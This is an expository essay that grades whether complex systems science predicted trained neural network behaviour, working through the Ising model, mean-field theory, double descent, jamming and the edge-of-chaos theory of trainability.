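# Has complex systems science predicted how trained neural networks behave?

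## What counts as a successful prediction

Complex systems science studies how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour that no part shows on its own, in systems such as ecosystems, financial markets, road traffic and the brain. Much of its mathematics comes from older physics. In the survey *Complex Systems*, Newman (2011) acknowledges that the field has no precise technical definition, repeats the physicist Doyne Farmer's remark that its theory is a series of short stories rather than a novel, and does not expect the stories ever to merge into a single theory. The field's claims therefore have to be judged one at a time.

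Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, also consist of many simple interacting parts. Researchers from four branches of complex systems science have made claims about how these networks behave.

Statistical physics calculates the bulk properties of matter from averages over its particles. The pressure in a bicycle tyre, for example, comes from molecules hitting the rubber, but calculating it doesn't require tracking any single molecule. The study of critical points, or criticality, deals with the exact conditions at which a material switches from one kind of collective behaviour to another, such as the temperature of about 770 °C at which an iron magnet loses its magnetism. Self-organization is order that nobody imposes from outside, like the pattern of small rolling cells that forms in a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below. Network science studies which parts of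 a system interact with each other. In an electricity grid, the layout of the lines strongly affects whether one failure cuts power to a street or a region. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) lists many more subfields, including evolutionary dynamics, urban science and econophysics, which applies methods from physics to markets.

### How a network learns

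A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

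The weights start out random, so at first the output is useless. Training needs a set of examples with right answers, the training data, and a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on them. For n examples xᵢ with right answers yᵢ,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f for the network and ℓ for the error on one example. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction,

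θ → θ − η∇L,

and repeats this many times. The factor η is the learning rate. Suppose a network had a single weight w and its loss were w², so that the gradient is 2w. Starting from w = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weight to 0.8, then to 0.64, and on towards the best value, zero. A learning rate of 1.1 takes it to −1.2, then to 1.44, and the loss grows without limit. In practice each step usually uses only a small random batch of the examples, which makes the path noisy; this is stochastic gradient descent.

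Learning rate, width and depth are hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training. A network can get a low loss on its training data by memorizing the answers, so researchers also measure the test loss, which is the loss on data not used in training.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the equations governing training are explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient and repeat the run. Ecologists and economists usually have to guess at the equations that govern their systems. Neural networks are therefore an unusually fair test for complex systems science, because poor measurement is rarely a good excuse for a failed prediction. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, since a huge number of weights influence one another in nonlinear ways and nobody has a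 simple description of the data.

### A worked example: the magnet

The Ising model of a magnet can illustrate most of the physics vocabulary. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats it as the emblematic toy model of collective behaviour. The model is a very large grid with an arrow on every square, pointing up or down. Each pair of neighbouring arrows lowers the energy by J if they agree and raises it by J if they disagree. Heat flips arrows at random.

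When the board is hot, up and down arrows balance out, so the average arrow m (the magnetisation) is zero. As the temperature T falls past the critical point, T_c ≈ 2.27 J (with temperature measured in units of energy), one direction becomes more common and the whole board becomes magnetic. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in collective behaviour as one quantity varies smoothly. The magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity used to identify which phase the board is in. The correlation length, the distance over which arrows tend to agree, grows as the temperature approaches T_c and becomes infinite there, so aligned patches of every size exist at once.

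Just below T_c the magnetisation follows a power law,

m ∝ (T_c − T)^β.

The fixed power β, called the exponent, is exactly 1/8 on the flat board and about 0.33 in the three-dimensional version. These values do not depend on the strength J, the spacing of the squares or weak interactions with more distant neighbours. The three-dimensional model also fits data on fluids near the high-pressure point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, even though a fluid has no lattice and no magnetism. Physicists call this universality, and systems that share the same exponents form a universality class. Universality is a large part of the appeal of doing physics on neural networks, because a crude model can still give the right number if most details do not affect it.

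Exact solutions are rare, however; Lars Onsager published the one for the flat board only in 1944. Mean-field theory is the usual shortcut. It replaces the four neighbours of an arrow by four copies of the average arrow m. An arrow in those surroundings has the average value tanh(4Jm/T), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. Since the arrow is itself typical, its average must equal m:

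m = tanh(4Jm/T).

Above T = 4J the only solution is m = 0. Below it, a non-zero solution appears and grows as the square root of 4J − T. So the approximation correctly predicts a phase transition, but it puts the critical point about 76% too high and makes β equal to 1/2 instead of 1/8. McKenzie describes the same pattern in mean-field theories generally, which often get the qualitative picture right but can fail badly where fluctuations are large. Mean-field theories improve as each part gets more neighbours, and become exact when it has infinitely many. This is why they suit neural networks better than chessboards. In an ordinary layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so width corresponds to the number of neighbours.

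Strictly speaking, the magnet model has a phase transition only on an infinite board; on a finite one, every property changes smoothly, however steeply. A sudden-looking change in one network is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition unless someone shows that it sharpens as the network grows. A power law also doesn't prove that a system is at a critical point. Newman describes several other ways a power law can arise, such as rich-get-richer growth, and reports that there is probably no single explanation for all of them. Some apparent power laws may not be power laws, since many other curves look straight over a short range on a log-log plot. McKenzie asks how many factors of ten a power law must span to be meaningful, but gives no number.

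*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches the loss to energy, the weights to the microscopic parts of a physical system, and the noise of stochastic gradient descent to temperature. Huang and Deng caution that the loss is not strictly an energy, partly because it depends on the data. They also warn that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so a network need not settle into the equilibrium that textbook thermodynamics assumes. Such a mapping leads to a prediction only when somebody uses it to work out something measurable about a trained network.

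### Four grades and six questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether it matters that a prediction came before the observation to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising fact by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

Later philosophers have mostly asked whether the data were used to build the theory, rather than when they were observed. John Worrall's example is the wave theory of light. A physicist can use the stripes from a two-slit experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The theory then fits the stripes, but this is no evidence that light is a wave, because the stripes were used to set the wavelength. Given that wavelength, the theory also implies a specific pattern for a one-slit experiment.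 A match with that pattern is evidence for the theory, and Worrall thinks it makes no difference whether anyone had already seen the pattern.

Worrall's distinction, together with the date, gives four grades for claims about neural networks. Each has a precedent in older science.

- Advance prediction: someone stated a claim about trained networks before anyone had observed the result. In 1919 two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to check Einstein's figure of 1.75 arcseconds for the bending of their light.
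- Independent calculation: someone computed a number for a known phenomenon from quantities measured separately from it. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory gave the right amount, and on the usual account he had not built it to do so.
- After-the-fact explanation: someone built or fitted a model after learning the result, and tested no new result. Chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston learned that some materials gain weight when they burn. Defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.
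- Failed prediction: the claim was specific enough to test and did not hold for trained networks. The mean-field exponent of 1/2 is this kind of failure for the flat magnet.

One theory can receive different grades for different claims. A theorem about infinitely wide networks receives no grade until someone trains a finite network and checks whether the prediction holds.

Worrall would presumably see little reason to rank an advance prediction above an independent calculation. Dates are still worth recording because outsiders cannot easily check what a theorist adjusted without saying so. Peter Lipton, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, observes that people who already know the answer may force a theory to fit it without noticing. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober add that real data contain noise, and a theory adjusted to fit the data may fit the noise too. Machine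 learning researchers have a similar worry, and their standard remedy is to keep test data apart from training data.

After-the-fact explanation still has some value. In Colin Howson's counterexample, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, counts the black tickets, and uses the count to estimate their proportion in the urn. The estimate is based on the data and is also well supported by them. But that support depends on a model of random draws that everybody already accepts, and theories of neural networks seldom rest on assumptions so widely accepted.

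Failed predictions need their own grade because some predictions succeed by luck. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, considers a test more severe the more likely a false hypothesis is to fail it. She discusses a study that compared so many infant experiences with so many later personality traits that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, if enough people compare neural networks with enough physical systems, some comparisons will work, and nobody can tell how impressive those successes are without also counting the failures.

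A grade leaves out a lot, so six questions also apply to each case. When did someone first state the claim, and when did someone first observe the effect? Did the claim specify a number, a direction, or only a resemblance? How many quantities did the theorists fit to the data? How large were the networks in the tests? Did anyone outside physics reach the same result independently? Has anyone who builds networks used the result?

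The number of fitted quantities matters because a power law has two free numbers, enough to pass exactly through any two points. Network size matters because many tests use small networks, while the largest have hundreds of billions of weights. Independent discovery can reduce the credit due to physics. In one small example, theorists who studied infinitely wide networks found that the random starting weights must shrink as one over the square root of the width, or the signals inside the network die out or explode. Simon and colleagues find this unsurprising. It is the rule that Yann LeCun and co-authors published in 1998, and it follows from the central limit theorem from ordinary statistics. The rule is correct and useful, but deriving it did not require complex systems science. Practical use includes AI safety, where some complexity researchers say that their tools can help.

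### What belongs to the field

The hardest part of judging the record of complex systems science is deciding which predictions belong to it. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, the leading centre for complexity research, defines the field narrowly. In a 2023 conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, *David Krakauer on Complexity, Agency, and Information*, he defined its subject as "teleonomic matter", or matter with purpose. In his view, all complex systems "internally encode the world in which they live". A microbe's genome, a brain and a computer all do this, but a hurricane and the Milky Way do not, however intricate their patterns. Krakauer also declined to define the field by its tools, saying that networks are one mathematical method among many and that power laws are found throughout physics.

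Carroll objected that, to him as a physicist, hurricanes, galaxies, chaos and power laws still seem important and ought to count, perhaps as a second domain within complexity. Krakauer partly agreed, accepting that there are connections to modern statistical mechanics, especially through Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that must gather information to sort hot molecules from cold ones. In a later episode, Carroll partly attributed the disagreement to Krakauer's worry about a definition that includes everything.

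In his survey, Newman counts a wide range of systems as complex, including crystals, magnets, glasses and superconductors, though people do not always think of them that way. Both camps trace their ideas to the physicist Philip Anderson, who published "More is different" in 1972. Newman credits the article with the first clear statement of the field's founding insight, that collections of particles obey laws that are hard to derive from the particles themselves. Krakauer credits Anderson with explaining that passing patterns, such as swirls of cream in coffee, are not complex because they store information poorly.

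Another view is that good complexity science is simply the physicist's way of working, applied to subjects physicists used to leave alone, such as markets or the Internet. This fits Newman's observation that many of the physicists in the field started out in the physics of solids and liquids. If this view is right, complexity science has no successes apart from those of physics, and it is a mistake to ask what it has contributed separately.

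Whether a correct mean-field calculation about wide networks counts as a success for complex systems science depends on how the field is defined. By Newman's definition it does, because the same calculation for a magnet would. On the deflationary view it is a success for physics, and the name "complexity" adds nothing. Krakauer's definition is harder to apply. A trained network seems to qualify as a complex system, since its weights encode a great deal about the data. But a network with random weights encodes nothing yet, and a calculation about how signals pass through it is much more like a calculation about a gas. On a strict reading, his definition would exclude such results and cover only those about how a network absorbs the structure of its data. (This is an inference from the definition; Krakauer did not discuss such cases with Carroll.) The narrower field may also have less to test.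 Krakauer told Carroll that there are stories and models, but no theory, of why ever more sophisticated purposeful agents should come into existence.

The audit uses the broad definition, mainly because it includes every success that complex systems science could plausibly claim, so a narrow definition can't explain a poor record. Any verdict that would change under Krakauer's definition is noted in the discussion of that case.

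### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues made the most ambitious recent claim for this kind of theory in April 2026. The fourteen authors, several of whom produced results that the paper surveys, argue that a real theory of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) is starting to emerge. They propose to call it "learning mechanics", after classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe coarse averages such as the loss rather than individual weights, and aim to be accurate about the typical case, whereas older learning theory sought guarantees about the worst case.

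They divide their evidence into five groups and compare each with something from physics. Simplified networks that a theorist can solve exactly are like the hydrogen atom. Limits such as infinite width are like the limit of infinitely many particles behind the gas laws. Simple regularities found by measurement are like Kepler's laws. Work on separating the effects of different hyperparameters is like the use of the Reynolds number, which lets engineers predict whether flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent without solving for the flow. Behaviour that recurs across very different networks is like universality.

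They set seven requirements for the finished theory:

- fundamental: it starts from the actual equations of training, and these must eventually explain any interim assumptions;
- mathematical: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive: simple, repeatable measurements support its claims;
- comprehensive: one picture covers the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights, without trying to describe everything;
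- intuitive: it prefers simple insight to technical difficulty;
- useful: it greatly reduces the tuning of hyperparameters, helps people design datasets and gives AI safety work a rigorous foundation;
- humble: it is explicit about where it stops working.

This list is demanding in most respects, but "predictive" is weaker than it sounds. It requires repeatable measurements, but it doesn't require that the claim come before them or that the theorist keep those data out of the fitting, so a curve fitted afterwards could qualify. Some of the evidence is roughly of this type. Researchers found by measurement that the test loss of large networks falls along power laws, and Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, although they see recent progress. They also grant that theory plays little part in the daily work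 of training networks.

They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that the networks most worth explaining are recent, that experiments are quick, and that mature sciences took decades too. This is a fair reason for hope, but it isn't evidence of successful predictions so far. Another objection is that the systems that theorists can solve are primitive compared with a large language model. They concede that building up to language models will be hard, but point to theories of small pieces that practitioners already find useful, such as rules for adjusting hyperparameters as a network grows.

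The demand for humility makes predictions harder to grade. Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. If they are right, a theory's success or failure on a small test network may not show whether it holds for large ones.

Simon and colleagues' paper also shows that the credit doesn't clearly belong to any one field. It reviews neighbouring research traditions, including "physics of deep learning", whose project they regard as arguably the same as their own. The review has no entry for complex systems science, although much of the work they draw on belongs to that field by Newman's definition.

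## Double descent, the second fall in test error

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. This conflicts with the trade-off described in statistics textbooks, where a model with too few parameters (in a network, the weights) misses real patterns and one with too many also fits noise in the training data. By that reasoning, test error should fall and then rise as parameters are added, forming a U-shaped curve.

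In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues proposed that the U is only the left part of a longer curve. As the model grows, test error falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

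A clear example is a two-layer network whose first layer stays random, so training is just a linear regression for the second layer. When the network was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. With many more features, it beat the best of the small models.

### The peak before it was famous

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that earlier researchers had noticed the effect, in reply to Belkin and colleagues' suggestion that they may have overlooked it. In 1989 F. Vallet and co-authors saw the peak in test error in simulations of linear classifiers on artificial data. They kept the model fixed and added examples, and for a while more data made the classifier worse. In 1990 Manfred Opper and co-authors proved, for very large linear models in particular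 settings, that test error is lower on either side of the point where the number of examples equals the number of parameters.

These physicists were developing a statistical mechanics of learning. Usually, a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, sometimes with added noise, and a "student" network learns from those examples. The theorist lets the numbers of examples and weights go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Chance differences between datasets then average out, and the student's typical error becomes a smooth function of the ratio.

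Outside physics, the pattern recognition researchers Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin analysed the peak for a standard linear classifier in 1998. Two years later Duin published curves from real data that, according to Loog and colleagues, look quite similar to Belkin's. The early work also showed that the peak appears when a linear model minimizes squared error, but not for the linear support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the widest possible gap between two classes.

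### Why the error peaks

The simplest case with a peak in test error is linear regression with p weights and n examples, where the true rule is also linear. Let g = p/n be the number of weights per example, r² the variance of the correct outputs (the signal strength), and s² the variance of the noise added to the training labels. When g is above 1, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly. Minimum-norm regression selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution.

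Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved this case exactly for the whole course of training. They split the inputs into independent directions, each with a number λ that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. If the weights start at zero, the error along one direction after training time t is

r² e^(−2λt/τ) + (s²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ))²,

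where τ sets the speed of learning. The first term is the part of the rule that the student hasn't learned yet. The second is noise that it has learned by mistake.

After long training the second term approaches s²/λ, which is very large when λ is small. Similarly, when the slope of a road is measured from two height readings a centimetre apart, a tiny error in either reading causes a large error in the slope. If λ is zero, the examples contain no information about that direction, so the weights never move along it and the student misses that part of the signal.

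The remaining step is to average over directions. For random inputs, the spread of λ follows a known law from random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Below the threshold every λ is positive and the average of 1/λ is g/(1 − g), so

error = s²g/(1 − g) for g < 1.

Above the threshold, n examples can cover only n of the p directions. The student misses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the signal, and the directions it does cover contribute noise:

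error = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

As g approaches 1 from either side, the smallest positive λ shrinks to zero and the error grows without limit. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Parameters per example, g | Missed signal | Learned noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

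(These errors are measured against the true rule. Tests against noisy labels would add another 0.25 to each.)

Error falls after the peak until g = 2, then rises towards 1, the error of a model that always answers zero, as the last row shows. The best large model here has three times the error of the small one at g = 0.5. This is because each extra weight in this set-up adds another piece of the rule to learn, so the task grows with the model. In Belkin and colleagues' experiments the task stays the same, and extra features let the model find a smoother function through the same points. The linear formula therefore explains the peak, but not why the largest networks tend to be the best.

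The formula for training over time also shows how to avoid the peak. Directions with small λ raise test error the most, but the student learns them slowest, so stopping early leaves most of the noise unlearned. In the case Advani and Saxe plotted, early stopping came within 3% of the best possible method.

### From linear models to trained networks

Advani and Saxe then tested whether the linear theory also holds for nonlinear networks. They trained a student network with a fixed random first layer on 300 noisy examples, and training too long did the most damage at about 300 hidden neurons, as the linear theory implies. When they trained both layers, the worst point moved to where the total number of weights equalled the number of examples, again as expected. The peak was finite this time, whereas the linear theory predicts that it diverges. Networks trained on 1,024 images to distinguish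 handwritten 7s from 9s showed the same pattern less clearly, partly because computing limits forced shorter training.

They also found that, with early stopping, the best student was the largest one they tried, which had over a thousand times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. The linear formula does not include this effect.

That was in October 2017, over a year before Belkin and colleagues' paper, which cites it among earlier observations. The journal version, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020), came out only after double descent was famous. Belkin and colleagues also cite a physics calculation from the mid-1990s, Bos and Opper's *Dynamics of Training*, which followed a network through training and described early stopping exactly.

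Belkin and colleagues' networks had a single hidden layer and were trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes. The threshold came at about 40,000 weights, because each image has ten target numbers. By the same calculation, fitting the ImageNet photo collection could take a billion weights, more than many image networks had at the time. Those smaller networks would be to the left of the peak, where the old U-shaped curve still applies.

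Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors applied the idea to modern deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). As the Alignment Newsletter explains, they replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest training set on which a given training procedure still gets its training error below a small tolerance. The peak in test error should come where this number matches the actual number of examples. By this measure, longer training can push a network past the threshold, just as extra width can. The definition gives no formula for the threshold, so researchers have to find it by training networks.

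### Grains that lock together

Meanwhile, a group of physicists mostly based in Lausanne and Paris had come to the same threshold from studying sand and glass. As grains are packed more densely into a box, at first they all fit without pressing on each other. At a critical density this becomes impossible and the pile turns rigid, a change physicists call jamming.

*The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) argued that fitting data is the same kind of problem. The weights correspond to the positions of the grains, the loss to their energy, and the number of examples per weight to the density. An example the network hasn't yet classified correctly by a set margin corresponds to two overlapping grains. To make the match exact, Geiger and colleagues used a loss that is zero for every example beyond the margin, because grains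 that don't touch exert no force. Others had already compared the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, to packed spheres. Geiger and colleagues expected deep networks to jam like ellipses instead, which can lock with fewer contacts than the grains have independent ways to move.

They argue that training can get stuck at a stable resting point with some error left only if the weights are held in place along every direction in which the loss would otherwise curve downwards. For networks with the usual activation (negative values become zero) and random data, a symmetry argument puts those directions at half of the total. Kinks in the loss surface hold the weights in place along up to a quarter of all directions, a figure the team measured in trained networks. The unsatisfied examples must account for the rest, so a stuck network needs at least one unsatisfied example for every four weights.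 Since there are only P examples, a network with more than 4P weights shouldn't get stuck. They therefore predict that the fitting threshold N* is at most 4P, and that the number of unsatisfied examples per weight jumps there from zero to at least 0.25.

To test them, the team trained networks of about 8,000 weights on random inputs with random labels. They found the jump, from zero to about 0.75, and networks of different depths behaved alike. It occurred at 2.8 to 2.9 examples per weight, which is roughly 0.35 weights per example. That is within the upper limit of 4 weights per example, but the limit is about eleven times too high to serve as an estimate. The team also found power laws in how narrowly the network satisfied or missed individual examples. They had not calculated the exponents beforehand, and the exponents changed with the activation function, so the universality is weaker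 than in the magnet.

This work did not address test error. A month later, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) did, using networks with five hidden layers trained to separate odd from even digits. As they widened the network, test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the jamming point, and then fell slowly up to the widest network they trained. Early stopping removed the cusp. The paper appeared in October 2018, two months before Belkin and colleagues' paper, which cites it and mentions the jamming connection. It came a year after Advani and Saxe's paper, which Spigler and colleagues call a natural predecessor.

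Spigler and colleagues noticed two differences from the older theory. First, test error kept falling as their deep networks grew, whereas in the perceptron it eventually increases with size, as in the last row of the worked example. Second, the threshold was not at one weight per example. The number of weights at the threshold was far smaller for real images than for random data, and it grew more slowly than the number of images. They could not predict how it grew and left that as an open problem.

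In January 2019, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues argued in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* that the cusp occurs because the size of the network's output diverges at the threshold. Beyond the threshold, networks that start from different random weights still learn slightly different functions. Using the theory of very wide networks, they calculated that these differences shrink as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of weights, and that the excess test error shrinks as their square, N^(−1/2). If so, averaging many networks should remove most of the excess. When they averaged 20 networks, the test error beyond the threshold became nearly flat, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The evidence for the exponent is weaker, because their curve for test error also has a correction term and three fitted constants. They concluded that, for a fixed computing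 budget, averaging several medium-sized networks just past the threshold works better than using one large network.

### Does the curve depend on how one counts?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar objected that some of the famous curves join two different graphs. Their simplest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of branching questions. A single tree can't have more end points than there are training examples. Once the tree reached that limit, the experimenters increased the parameter count by averaging more trees. Test error follows an ordinary curve as the tree grows and another as trees are added, and the peak is where the experiment switches from one to the other. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching at a different point.

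The change is harder to see in linear regression. Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n independent directions, and extra features only improve the choice of those directions. When Curth and colleagues replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how strongly each prediction depends on individual training labels, the test-error curves became U-shaped again.

This doesn't contradict the formulas above, which are correct for the raw count, but it does weaken the claim that double descent overturned classical statistics, at least for these models. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and called them a natural next question. Spigler and colleagues changed only the width in their experiments, so the cusp can't have come from a switch made by the experimenters. Belkin and colleagues' network experiment is more open to this objection. They started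 each network below the threshold from the weights of a smaller trained one, and each network above it from random weights. They also changed the learning-rate schedule at the threshold. When they repeated the digits experiment with random starts throughout, the results were noisier but still showed double descent. It is still an open question whether wide networks have a hidden switch like the one in linear regression, though this seems plausible to the extent that they behave like linear models with random features.

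### The grades, and a late forecast

The peak in linear models is an independent calculation. Vallet's simulations came first, and Opper's group then derived the result.

For networks with trained hidden layers, Advani and Saxe come close to an advance prediction, since they used linear theory, which required no fitting, to decide where to look. But they published the theory and simulations together, and Belkin and colleagues credit Bos and Opper with an earlier observation in neural networks, so it is safer to classify the result as an independent calculation. "One parameter per example" fails as a general prediction for deep networks, because Spigler and colleagues fitted images with far fewer weights than that.

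The jamming analogy predicted the sudden jump in unsatisfied examples in advance, though its numerical limits were loose and relied partly on measurements from trained networks. It explained the peak in test error after the fact. The N^(−1/2) decay counts as an independent calculation rather than an advance prediction, because the team had already seen a slow decline when they derived the exponent. All of these tests used small networks and simple data. Huang and Deng say there is still no complete theory of the curve for nonlinear deep networks. Under Krakauer's narrow definition of complexity, the linear result would probably not count, since it describes random inputs and noise rather than a system that encodes its world.

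Nobody used the 1990 result to forecast the behaviour of deep networks, partly because the peak is easy to miss. Belkin and colleagues point out that it occupies a narrow range of model sizes, that early stopping and other standard precautions flatten it, and that statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. The physicists' choice of axis must also have made the result harder to apply. They plotted error against examples per parameter, which is useful for deciding how much data to collect, but someone choosing the size of a network would have had to read the plot from right to left.

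Anyone who had extrapolated the linear formula to deep networks in 1990 would also have been right about the peak but wrong about very large models, which turned out to be the ones that mattered. Practitioners learned how those models behave by building them. By 2017, a tutorial by the machine learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov was recommending networks big enough to fit the training data easily. Advani and Saxe's analysis also implies that this kind of overtraining cannot occur when a network sees each example only once, as is roughly the case for much of a large language model's training text.

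## The edge of chaos and which deep networks can be trained

Very deep networks were hard to train for a long time. To find the gradient, a computer works backwards from the output layer by layer, and each layer multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is usually below 1, almost no signal reaches the early layers and their weights barely change. If it is usually above 1, the updates become enormous. Researchers had described the first problem, called vanishing gradients, by the early 1990s. From 2016, a group mostly at Stanford and Google used a theory that physicists had developed for chaos to calculate when gradients vanish or explode.

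### From chaos in time to chaos in depth

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed how an untrained network behaves when left alone. Every neuron in it acts on every other through random weights, and the activity changes continuously in time. In their mean-field theory, the network has two phases. When the weights are weak, the activity dies out. Above a critical weight strength, the activity becomes chaotic, so two almost identical starting states soon lead to completely different activity.

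Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, describes the original transition as gradual, with the rate at which neighbouring states separate rising smoothly from zero. Pazó also found that some other neuron response functions make the transition abrupt.

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues applied the same approach to layered networks, with depth in place of time. Each neuron in these networks also has a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. Poole and colleagues drew the weights at random with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width, and the biases with variance σ_b². Below, "weight variance" means σ_w², not σ_w²/N.

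The first step is to follow one input. Let q be the mean square of the weighted sums in a layer. Each sum has many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the sums follow a bell curve, and

q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

Here φ is the neuron's nonlinear function, z is a standard normal random number and E is the average over z. This is the mean-field step, which replaces the sum over actual neurons with an average over a bell curve. For tanh networks, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the size of the input.

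The second step is to send another input through the same network and track the correlation c between the two sets of sums. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a possible resting value. If the inputs differ slightly, so that c = 1 − ε, the gap in the next layer is about χ₁ε, where

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

and φ′ is the slope of φ. A layer multiplies a small difference by the slope at each neuron and then mixes the results with random weights. On average, the squared size of the difference grows by the factor χ₁.

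When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Any two inputs, such as a photo of a cat and a photo of a truck, become more alike with each layer until the last layers can't separate them. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where even nearly identical photos drift apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. In both phases, the deepest layers retain almost no information about how similar the inputs were. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is the edge of chaos. Large weights push a network towards chaos, and biases push it towards order because they add the same numbers whatever the input is.

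Poole and colleagues simulated random networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the results closely matched these equations. Correlations took about 20 layers to settle. The group mainly wanted to know how complicated a function a deep network can compute. They fed in a circle of inputs and showed that in the chaotic phase the circle's curvature grows exponentially with depth, which a shallow network cannot reproduce efficiently. Based on that result alone, one might have chosen to start networks well inside the chaotic phase.

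### How far a signal travels

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, asked which of these random networks can be trained. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks by the factor χ₁ per layer, or as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, with

ξ = −1/ln χ₁.

This depth scale ξ plays the same role as the correlation length in the magnet, and it also becomes infinite at the critical point. In the chaotic phase, a similar formula gives the number of layers over which correlations approach their fixed value.

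On the backward pass, each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by the same factor, χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. They are actually the same weights, but the formula still agreed well with measurements on random networks of 240 layers.

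The sums are easy for ReLU, the activation that replaces negative values with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. Half the sums are positive on average, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. With a weight variance of 1.8, χ₁ is 0.9 and ξ is about 9.5 layers. Over 50 layers the squared gradient shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 of its value. With a weight variance of 2.2 it would instead grow about 117-fold. (Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their full theory, because in some phases the size of the signal never settles. At 1.8 it does.)

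They then proposed that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than ξ. To test this, they trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes), with a bias variance of 0.05 and weight variances from 1 to 4. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, so the deepest trainable networks were near the edge of chaos.

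The theory predicts the shape of this limit but not the factor of six, which Schoenholz and colleagues fitted to their first MNIST results. They wrote that it would be interesting to understand why this factor holds. At a depth of 6ξ, differences between inputs have shrunk by a factor of about 400. The same curve also matched the results for CIFAR-10, for longer training and for a different training algorithm.

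Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) repeated the MNIST test in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*. They put the edge at a weight variance of 1.76 for a bias variance of 0.05. Networks that started there learned efficiently up to about 270 layers, but deeper ones performed worse, even though the simple rule sets no depth limit on the edge, where ξ is infinite.

Vanishing gradients were already well known, so these rates are an independent calculation of a known effect. The result on dropout is closer to an advance prediction. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step to reduce memorization. Two copies of the same image then pass through slightly different networks and come out slightly different, so c = 1 is no longer a resting value. Any amount of dropout therefore removes the critical point and keeps ξ finite.

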